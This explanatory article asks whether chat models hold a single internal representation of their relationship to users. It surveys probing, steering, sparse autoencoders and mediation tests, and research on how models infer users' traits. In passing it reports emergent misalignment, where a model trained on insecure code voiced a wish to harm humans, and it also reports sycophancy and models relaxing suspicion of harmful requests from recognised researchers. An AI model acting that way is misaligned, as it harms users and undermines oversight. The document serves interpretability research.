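# Do language models learn a general model of their relationship to humans?

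## The question and the background it needs

A chat model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to hold conversations. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on chat models, and a single model may answer millions of people. In one afternoon it may tutor a nine-year-old in fractions and leave the last step for the child to finish, tell an engineer bluntly that their code is missing a check, and politely refuse to help a stranger get into someone else's email account.

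Do all three replies have a common cause inside the network? Training may have produced a single internal representation of "the person I serve" and of what the assistant owes that person, and this representation may shape the assistant's conduct wherever it works. We call this hypothetical representation a relationship template.

The same replies could also come from separate habits: a tutoring manner learned from textbooks, a reviewing manner learned from programmers' forums, and refusals learned in safety training. Or the network could have a general mechanism for working out how any character in a text treats any other, and apply it to the assistant as it would to a butler in a novel. These possibilities produce much the same conversations in ordinary use, so reading transcripts will not show which is correct. Researchers have to look inside the network, or change its training and see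 what else changes.

### A user, a kind and a relationship

Phrases like "the model's view of people" cover three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is a user model, which is whatever the network represents about the particular person in the conversation, such as age, expertise or intent. Because this can be wrong, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, study what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is true. Their thirteen attributes include continent, income and trust in AI. Sometimes the user model represents a named individual. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's e-mail address into the text the model reads, and Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that some leading models can become less suspicious of a potentially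 harmful request when the user is an AI researcher they recognise.

A separate concept, that of humans in general, includes knowledge that people sleep, forget passwords and dislike condescension, and doesn't require any particular person to be present. Any network trained on a large share of the web has a great deal of this knowledge.

A representation of the relationship would cover what the assistant owes the person, what it wants from them and what it expects of them. In the fractions lesson, it might owe the child understanding more than a quick answer, expect mistakes, and want nothing back. (If it wanted praise, it would make a worse tutor.)

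A network can have a detailed model of its user and a rich concept of humans without representing a relationship to them. To continue a teenager's letter to her grandmother, a network that only continues letters has to track the writer's age and the sort of news grandmothers ask for, but it serves neither of them. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on how much GPT-3.5 could infer about people from their essays, mentions con artists, who need a detailed picture of the victim to keep a long deception going. A family doctor might have exactly the same picture of the same person. The doctor and the con artist differ in what they intend to do for or to that person, and no amount of information about the person specifies that intention.

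The post also suggests that chat training may create a special role for the current user, and that a model may have a different kind of relationship to that user than to humans in general. It leaves this idea for others to investigate. Showing that a network tracks its user's age, however accurately, does not help determine whether the idea is right.

### The layout of a chat

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the network receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only continues it. Software turns the list of messages into a single transcript and inserts special tokens that mark where each turn starts and who is speaking. The usual roles are user, assistant and system, which is for standing instructions at the top. The special tokens can differ even between chat models built from the same base, as they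 do for two models built from Mistral-7B. When a reply is due, the software typically adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the network generates the reply one token at a time. Without that marker, the network may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

User and assistant are therefore two slots in one document, and the same network can write either. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 openly available models answer a question and then write the user's next turn. A genuine follow-up would react to the answer, for example by correcting it or asking for clarification. Such follow-ups were rare when the models always picked the most likely next token. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 family solved 96.8% of a set of school maths problems, but fewer than 1% of the user turns it wrote were genuine follow-ups. A common failure was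 to repeat the original question.

Sampling tokens with more randomness raised a mid-sized Qwen model's score on the same problems from 0% to 22%, so the model still had some of the ability. Writing as a user is also a different skill from understanding one, so clumsy user turns are weak evidence about the model's picture of the user.

The user marker names a role that anything can fill, including another AI program. Any relationship template a model learns might apply to whatever fills that role, rather than to humans in particular.

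### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train the network in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, as an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. This produces a base model. Predicting human writing well requires some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A base model has therefore already learned a lot about how people relate to one another, though little of it concerns an AI and its user.

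Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example dialogues. They may then train it to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass some check. Strictly, "the assistant" is the character whose turns the network writes. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network, as one would a character from its author. Under their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines a character the network could already write.

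The first phase takes most of the training time. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of a model's training. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two model sizes, producing the finished base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

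The training phases overlap in content. Before post-training began, the Olmo team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a middle stage of 100 billion tokens. Even the base model was therefore trained on assistant-like text, so a trait found in a modern base model may still come partly from chat data.

### Activations and directions

Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The models that researchers usually study have a few dozen layers, and each list has several thousand numbers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Anything the network picks up about a user from the first message can affect the reply only through these activations, so they must contain the user model. They must also contain a relationship template, at least while the network is using it.

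Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. According to a popular hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving one way makes a text more positive and moving another way makes it more truthful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and many other concepts, but the days of the week lie on a circle. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the claim that every concept is a direction is almost certainly false for today's language models, but some concepts come close enough to make methods that rely on directions worth using.

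One case in the survey bears directly on relationships. Researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations. They were 62–75% accurate when they looked for black and white stones, but 99% accurate when they looked for "my" and "your" stones, because the network had encoded the board relative to the player. Searching for the wrong concept can make a clear representation look faint. Anyone looking for "humans" inside a chat model could make the same mistake if the network encodes "the one I am answering" instead.

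### A probe and a steering step in two dimensions

Suppose a network's activations consisted of only two numbers, and a researcher recorded them for many conversations with novices and many with experts. The novices' points centre on (1, 1) and the experts' on (3, 2). Within each group the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Taking the spread into account, the best probe here gives the second number double weight:

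score = first number + 2 × second number

The average novice scores 3 and the average expert 7, so 5 is a sensible cutoff. A new user whose activation is (1.5, 1) scores 3.5 and counts as a novice.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs. A common choice is to add the difference between the two averages, which is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). The new user's activation becomes (3.5, 2) and the score rises to 7.5. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe now classifies the user as "expert", so this result doesn't show that the direction affects behaviour. If the model then stops using everyday analogies and starts using technical terms, the direction has some influence on what it writes.

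The probe's weights point along (1, 2), but the steering step points along (2, 1). A step of the same length along the probe's weights would move the user to (2.5, 3), which scores even higher, at 8.5. But the second number would then be two standard deviations above the expert average, and few real conversations would have a value that high.

Real models show a similar gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models, holding constant how much each push disturbed unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of averages than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher who finds a good probe for some attitude toward users, steers along it and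 sees little effect may simply have used the wrong direction for steering.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports steering a model along a direction between the user's role and the assistant's. At one layer, steering toward the user's role raised the average rating of how user-like the model's messages were from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering toward the assistant's role lowered it to 1.05. The model therefore has a usable representation of who is speaking, but whether it also represents how one speaker relates to the other is a separate question.

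Without a steering test, a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average. With negated statements, several base models represented the truth in their activations but failed to use it, and post-training corrected their answers. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the answers used information that the network already represented. It might similarly connect an existing concept of a service relationship to the assistant's turns, though judging a text is very different from dealing with a person.

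### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and steering require somebody to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Nearly all the weights z are zero for any given token, because training rewards accurate reconstruction but limits how many directions can be in use at once. The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and that only a few are active at a time, so the dictionary has to be long. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used one with 73,728 directions for a model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the passages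 that activate it most strongly.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses this method to identify features of the assistant, including validating the user, offering help, providing reassurance and inviting further questions. These look like parts of a stance toward people, but it is harder to tell whether they belong together, because the method splits activations into many parts whether or not they do.

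The names given to these directions may also be unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues fixed key components of their autoencoders at or near random values and compared these partly random versions with fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their directions were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of four standard designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A plausible label is therefore only tentative evidence of what a direction represents, and each direction needs its own steering test with random directions for comparison.

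### Why the answer matters

Marks and colleagues describe how Anthropic audits its Claude models before release, using probes for a chosen set of traits that includes deception. If a relationship template exists, developers could use a similar probe to track how the assistant relates to people in tutoring, coding and other settings, and one correction could carry over to all of them. If the assistant instead has separate habits for each setting, developers would need to check and correct each one separately.

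Damage to a shared representation could spread just as widely. Marks and colleagues recount experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training may have damaged how the assistant relates to the people it works for, or it may have changed the assistant's whole character, including how it relates to users. Side effects like this and successful probes both have more than one explanation, so showing that a model has a relationship template requires stricter tests.

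## What would count as evidence for or against a relationship template

To be testable, the template hypothesis needs a definition that a real network could fail to meet. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must make robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state must help cause that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because the behaviour of a driver using it has nothing to do with the ink.

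Applied to a chat model, the hypothesis is that the network has one internal state, encoded the same way in every setting, that represents what the assistant owes a person, wants from them and expects of them. The assistant's conduct when tutoring, coding and refusing would depend on that state. A strict version adds that the state is specific to humans, so it changes when the assistant is talking to an AI program. A looser version applies to whoever is in the user's role.

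There are three rival accounts.

Instead of a general relationship template, a model might learn a separate habit for each setting. In the extreme case, the network would be a look-up table that only retrieves stored responses. Yetman argues that this doesn't fully explain language models, partly based on a network trained on Othello games. When researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible game tree, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. But habits can be more flexible than a table. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. Her arrival doesn't show whether she has a map or just turns right whenever she is lost, which in her town happens to lead to the school.

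**General machinery.** The network represents how any character relates to any other, and it uses the same machinery for the assistant and its user as for a butler and his employer.

**An assistant trait**, such as carefulness, stays the same whoever the assistant deals with. A careful assistant checks a pupil's sum and also the totals in a spreadsheet that nobody will read.

These accounts can be partly true together. Post-training might, for instance, take a piece of general machinery and fix its setting for the assistant.

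### Six tests

The table gives what each account predicts. The entries are deductions from the accounts, not experimental results.

| Test | Template | Separate habits | General machinery | Assistant trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the representation | Yes | Yes, within a setting | Yes | Yes, though what it reads is the trait |
| The same probe works in new settings | Yes | Poorly | Yes, and in fiction | Yes, and in tasks without a user |
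| Editing it changes behaviour | Yes | Yes, within a setting | Yes | Yes |
| One edit shifts many behaviours | Yes, in conduct toward users | No | Yes, and between fictional characters | Yes, and in work that involves nobody |
| It distinguishes humans from other partners | Yes, in the strict version | Only where training examples did | Yes, as it would any two characters | No |
| Training in one setting changes conduct in others | Yes, toward users | Little | Yes, and in fiction | Yes, in everything the assistant does |

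All four accounts predict that reading or editing a representation within one setting will succeed. These experiments are the most common, but a positive result does little to show which account is correct. The tests in the later rows distinguish the accounts better, provided they include fictional characters and tasks without a user as comparisons.

### What a successful probe has read

A probe can succeed by inferring something that the network itself never inferred. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that if every prompt produces distinct activations, anyone can extract from the activations whatever they could extract from the prompt. If the text of a conversation shows that the user is a child, a strong enough probe will detect that from the activations, whether or not the network has inferred it.

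Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe could solve this control task only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one, so the complex probe's near-perfect score on real labels is much weaker evidence about the network.

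*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task must give a word such as "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the task may be trivial and unlike natural language. Researchers can instead design the control around the cue they suspect the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that cue was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still outperformed that control in all 50 cases. A study of users could control for topic by shuffling labels among conversations on the same topic.

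*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a probe can pass the control task and still detect the wrong property. For example, a probe for "someone I should protect" might detect spelling mistakes, which children make more often, and it would pass because it doesn't rely on memorisation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives a real example of how easy it is to choose too specific a label. It reports activations that predicted how a model would classify incoherent statements. The model's errors suggested that these activations represented something broader than impossibility, roughly that a statement is hard to interpret in the ordinary way.

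Testing the probe in a new setting is a better check. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The original statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give.

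Herrmann and Levinstein make this kind of transfer one of their four standards for a belief-like representation. They call it uniformity, and it requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. They say a network that tracked truth separately in each subject might in some sense have beliefs, but it would have no single representation of them. Similarly, if a probe trained on tutoring fails on coding, that supports the view that the model has separate habits for each, but only weakly, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends partly on the decoding methods available.

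### Revealed belief, consistency and control

A probe's readings also need to be checked against other evidence. Because a model's representation of its user can be wrong, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, compares the readings with the model's behaviour as well as with the facts about the user.

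The method appends follow-up questions z₁, z₂ and so on to a conversation x. The model can answer each question well only by assuming something about the user. One question for nationality is where to renew a driver's licence. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user lives in Japan. A second language model judges what the first model assumed in each reply, and the average or majority verdict is the revealed belief, A_revealed(x). A model may assume the United States by default when it knows nothing about the user, so the main dataset includes only cases where a cue about the user made the right answer more probable than it was without the cue.

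Now let h be the model's activations on the conversation and Â(h) the value that a decoder, such as a probe, reads from them. *Consistency* is how often the reading matches the revealed belief:

Â(h) = A_revealed(x)

*Control* concerns edits. The researcher changes h to h′ so that the decoder reads a chosen new value a′, and then asks the follow-up questions again. Control is how often the revealed belief has moved to the new value:

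A_revealed(x; h → h′) = a′

A third measure, *decoder-control alignment*, is how often the decoder's reading of the edited activations matches the model's behaviour after the edit, even if the edit missed its target. If an edit meant to produce "Japan" produces only "no idea", and the decoder also reads "no idea", control has failed but the decoder still matches the behaviour.

A decoder can have consistency without control, as one of Transluce's did. Models can also use information to different degrees. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the activations of a small Llama model contained the user's age, but the model did poorly at acknowledging it or acting on it. Steering toward the user's age group improved both, so the model could use the information but mostly didn't without steering.

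Choi and colleagues caution that meeting both criteria doesn't identify one representation as the model's true one, and that a true one may not be well defined. Their definitions also concern facts about the user, which don't show how the assistant relates to the user. A doctor and a con artist, for example, would name the same licence office. To reveal a relationship, the follow-up questions have to make the assistant's interests conflict with the user's, for instance by giving the assistant the chance to mention a harmful mistake that the user hasn't noticed.

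### How much of an effect passes through the representation

Mediation analysis combines reading and editing a representation to test whether a cue changes the model's output by changing that representation. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues do this in two steps, measuring how cues in a conversation change the model's representation of the user and then how editing that representation changes the output. Both effects can be real and still explain only a small part of the cue's effect on the output, so it helps to measure all three effects on the same scale.

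In a hypothetical example, an assistant refuses 20% of requests for a strict fasting plan, but 50% when the user adds "I'm fourteen".

total effect of the cue = 50 − 20 = 30 points

The researcher has a candidate direction for "someone I should protect". They leave the cue out of the text and set the activations along that direction to their value when the cue is present. Refusals rise to 38%.

effect through the representation = 38 − 20 = 18 points

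effect by other routes = 50 − 38 = 12 points

Any edit to the activations might have made the assistant more hesitant, so the researcher tries a random edit of the same size. With that edit, refusals rise to 24%.

effect beyond a random edit = 38 − 24 = 14 points

On these numbers, the content of the edit explains 14 of the 30 points, a little under half.

The reverse experiment is also worth running. The researcher leaves "I'm fourteen" in the text but sets the direction to the value it has without the cue. If refusals fall well below 50%, the assistant was relying on the representation. If they stay at 50%, the representation can raise refusals, but the cue can also raise them without it, perhaps because the assistant has a separate habit of responding to stated ages.

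A random steering direction used as a baseline can itself change the behaviour being measured. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories toward a category of event labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.58 points. The chosen direction produced a rate 23.70 points above the random one, but only about 17 points above no steering. Subtracting the random baseline therefore made the effect look bigger, and a single random direction isn't enough to tell how typical that baseline was.

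Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used stronger controls on four chat models and seven behaviours. Raj compared each edit with 20 random directions of equal size, 20 directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a set of random edits that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit did. The real edits moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 points in the intended direction, while the effects of all three kinds of control stayed near zero.

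### Edits that leave the normal range

Random baselines don't rule out every false success. An edit can produce activations that would never occur in a real conversation, and the network may respond through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily editing activations can move them outside their natural range. In one example, all the natural activations of one kind lie within a circle. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the circle's right edge with the second coordinate of a point at its top gives a point about 41% further from the centre than the edge is, even though each value is natural on its own. The paper also examines three common editing methods on real networks, including adding a difference of averages, and all three shifted activations away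 from their natural distribution.

In one worked example, a tiny network has a unit that stays inactive for every natural input. Adding the difference between two classes' average activations flipped the network's decision in both test cases. In one case, the flip came entirely from the inactive unit switching on, and it disappeared when the edited activations were ones that natural inputs could produce. The experiment had seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use for natural inputs.

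A simple check is to measure how far an edit ends up from the normal average. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during post-training, measures this distance with each direction scaled by its usual spread, and flags anything beyond 2. In the earlier two-number example, the step along the probe's weights ended √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 from the expert average, so the library would flag it. The step along the difference of averages ended only 0.5 away.

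Grant and colleagues also point out that an edit can be harmless in one context but change the model's answer in another. This matters for anything meant to work across settings. Testing every context is impossible, so they recommend testing edits in several and reporting how far the edited activations are from the model's usual ones.

### One edit, several tasks

The hypothesis predicts that a single edit will change how the assistant treats users in settings that have little else in common. The table below continues the invented example. Every row uses the same edit, and the net change is the edited rate minus the random-edit rate.

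| Task and what the researcher counts | No edit | Edit | Random edit | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting plan: refuses | 20% | 38% | 24% | +14 |
| Maths lesson: leaves the last step to the pupil | 30% | 52% | 31% | +21 |
| Code review: warns of a risk the user didn't ask about | 40% | 55% | 42% | +13 |
| Upset user: suggests talking to someone they trust | 35% | 54% | 36% | +18 |
| Story: an innkeeper warns a young traveller | 45% | 47% | 46% | +1 |
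| Unattended job: double-checks file totals | 60% | 59% | 61% | −2 |

All four behaviours toward users rise and the two comparison rows barely move, which is roughly the pattern a template would produce. If only the fasting row had changed, separate habits would be the better explanation. A large rise for the innkeeper would have pointed to a general mechanism that isn't specific to the assistant and its users, and a large rise in the unattended job would have pointed to a trait the assistant shows even without a user present.

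Even this pattern has another explanation. The edit may have made the network represent the user as younger, and four separate habits may each respond to age. The network would then have a model of the user but no representation of a relationship. To rule this out, the researcher has to measure how the network represents the user's age, expertise and mood after the edit, and show that these haven't changed. This is probably the hardest control to get right, because in most text, protecting someone goes along with thinking they are vulnerable.

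General damage can also look like a shared cause, since a damaged model may hedge or refuse everywhere. Raj chose edits that lowered scores only slightly on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The edits still lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Testing edits in both directions helps to reveal damage. In free-form answers, Raj's edits moved sycophancy as intended, from 2.29 on a four-point scale down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. Made-up content rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, which looks more like general damage than control over that behaviour.

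The way researchers score answers can also mislead them. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer letters and about zero with the letters reversed. At least part of the effect seems to have come from steering the model toward a letter rather than the answer it stood for. Free-form replies avoid this problem.

Raj also built such a table from real measurements, steering one behaviour at a time and measuring the six others. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. Across 1,176 measurements, the average shift in the other behaviours peaked at about 3.6 points, at layers a little under halfway through the network, and was between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths tested. None of the steering directions was meant to capture a relationship, so the result doesn't count against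 a template. It does suggest that spillovers of a few points are ordinary, and that a template would have to produce clearly larger ones.

### Partners, further training and unrelated causes

Researchers can test whether a representation is about humans by keeping the wording of a request fixed and changing only whether it is said to come from a person, an AI program or a company's automated system. A different reading for humans would fit the strict version of the hypothesis, but the general machinery account also predicts a difference. The two accounts make different predictions when the same edit is made with fictional characters, as in the innkeeper row.

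The training test uses fine-tuning instead of an edit. Researchers might train a model to ignore what users ask for in coding tasks, then see whether it becomes a worse tutor. A shared representation could explain a decline, but so could general damage to the model or a change in the assistant's whole character. To test for mediation, researchers can give a maths lesson with the candidate representation restored to its value before fine-tuning. If the model tutors well again, the representation was responsible for at least part of the decline.

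Similar conduct in many settings is, on its own, weak evidence of a common cause. Yetman cites the language model BERT, which did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied partly on a rule of thumb that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". BERT failed on a dataset where the rule gives wrong answers. An assistant could likewise seem considerate everywhere because developers rewarded gentle wording in each setting separately. Useful tests are those where gentle wording conflicts with the user's interests.

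### Comparing base and post-trained models

If a representation passes these tests, researchers can compare the assistant with its base model to find out where the representation came from. They give both models the same transcripts in the same chat format, train a probe on each model, and test each probe on the other. They then make the same edit in both models.

If the base model already has the representation, and editing it changes the assistant's turns that the base model writes, then the mechanism already worked before post-training. If the representation can be read from the base model, but editing it changes those turns only after post-training, then post-training connected existing knowledge to the assistant's behaviour. Laubrock found a change of that kind for negated statements. If the representation appears only after post-training, post-training may have created it.

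That last conclusion is the hardest to support. A probe can miss information that is there, and post-training may have moved a representation to a new direction instead of creating a new representation. Base models may also have already been trained on chat data, so researchers who want to trace a representation to ordinary human writing need a version from before that training, such as an early version of Olmo 3.

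Evidence that the assistant inherited its representation of relationships from the base model also doesn't distinguish a template from general machinery, because a base model trained on millions of stories should represent how characters treat each other. To tell them apart, we need to know whether post-training left the assistant using that machinery afresh in each conversation or gave it an attitude toward users that persists when the setting changes.

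## How a model infers who its user is

In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower in a chat and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the assistant gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing, in Tokyo, it would have given the rate for the yen. In this example, a cue in the text leads to an inference about the user, and the inference changes the answer. The cue and the answer are visible in the chat, but the inference is harder to establish, because the words "Eiffel Tower" might make "euro" more likely even if the network represents nothing about the user.

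### Early probes and a dashboard

In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an openly available chat model from Meta. They also built a dashboard that displayed these readings during a conversation and let people edit them. For example, a user could raise the socioeconomic status setting and then ask for the same travel advice again.

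The probes seemed very accurate. In a talk, Viegas (2024), a member of the group, reported 97% accuracy for the direction that marks lower socioeconomic status. Viegas also pointed out that when a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and the probe classifies them as wealthy, it may be detecting either the network's representation of the user (a "world model") or only the user's choice of words (a "word model").

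Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went back to the 2024 probes with a simple comparison. A classifier that saw only the words in the users' turns, and no activations at all, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Garg calls a score of this kind the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. A probe is informative about the network to the extent that it climbs from one toward the other:

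share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the ceiling is 1 and a probe scores 0.97. If the floor is 0.95, the probe has recovered 0.02 of a possible 0.05, or 40%. If the floor is 0.60, the same score means it has recovered more than 90%. The users in the 2024 data revealed who they were so plainly that there was almost nothing left to infer. This made the floors so high that the published accuracies can't establish whether LLaMA-2 had a model of its user.

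A probe's starting point also matters. The forum post *What gives you away* replicated the group's probes and measured how single phrases changed the gender reading. A neutral message already read as male with a probability of 0.94. "Dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Probabilities near 1 are compressed, so the two effects are easier to compare on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where the three readings are about 2.75, 5.5 and 0. Each phrase moved the reading by about 2.75, in opposite directions. "Mum of three" lowered the probability only to 0.50 because the reading started so far toward "male".

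### From the inference to the answer

Even a probe that beats its floor could be reading something the network never uses. The same group's 2025 mediation study therefore tested both links in the chain, on several open chat models. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT and LLaMA play users of different ages, genders, incomes and levels of education. (They dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.)

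To test how cues affect the model's inference, the researchers deleted individual words from the user's messages and measured how much the probe's reading changed. They also found that probes trained only on the role-played conversations predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. This is a harder test than the original data, but a classifier given only the text might also have done well, since Reddit commenters also mention things that suggest their gender, such as a wife or a beard.

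To test whether the model's inference about the user affects its answers, the researchers shifted the activations along the probe's direction while the model responded to 120 requests. The shift had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for this, because damage wouldn't be expected to raise prices steadily.

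So these models have directions that can change their answers in the way a belief about the user would. It is less clear how much of an ordinary hint's effect passes through those directions. The group describes the analysis as delicate, because the cues are subtle and many other things vary along with them.

### Names, jobs and tastes

Putting misleading words in the text can make a word-based explanation less plausible. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class and also mentioned somebody different. One user is a poor white woman with a rich neighbour, so a probe that only checked for the word "rich" would get her class wrong. They trained probes on four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and translated a quarter of the prompts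 into ten other languages so that the probes wouldn't depend on English wording.

They then applied the probes to users who had disclosed only a name, a job or a taste. With Magistral, a French model, the gender probe ranked a randomly chosen, typically female first name as more female than a typically male one 98.9% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.989). For jobs, the gender readings followed the share of women in each occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

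The readings also resembled human stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated how masculine, white and upper-class they considered things like golf, pastries and minivans. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that people clearly rated differently and checked whether the model's readings put them in the same order. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the order matched on 80.3% of pairs for gender and race and 68.3% for class.

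These associations probably come from ordinary pre-training. In a sample of OLMo's public training text, the researchers counted how often the people doing each job or sport were women. The counts correlated at nearly 0.8 with the gender that the model's activations implied when a user mentioned the same job or sport.

Changing these representations also changed answers. When the researchers pushed activations along the race direction, a model's guess about where the user's parents came from moved between France and Nigeria. Pushing along the class direction moved its guess about the user's home between Manhattan and the South Bronx.

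When asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5, whose activations outsiders can't read, declined to choose between two jobs more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. But when a note in its memory mentioned the user's sport and not their gender, it did choose. It recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women.

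Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the model refuses to reason from stated gender but acts on gender it has inferred. That is plausible, but the sport may also have affected the choice directly, since a boxer might be more likely to enjoy carpentry whatever their gender. Either way, the refusal seems to depend on the wording of the request. It looks more like a separate habit than part of a general rule about how gender should affect advice to the person the model serves, since a general rule should have covered the sports as well.

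### The topic may be doing the work

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) relates the size of a change in a model's activations to the size of the change in its answer. Yan, Wu and Le wrote pairs of dialogues that matched turn by turn. In one dialogue, the user's messages contained incidental cues, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or a question about playground games. The other dialogue replaced these cues with neutral phrases. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. They subtracted the activations for the neutral dialogue from those for the cued one, then compared the length of this difference with how much the list of films had changed.

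The two were correlated, at up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models tested. The correlation was weak for cues associated with white users, which didn't shift any model's recommendations.

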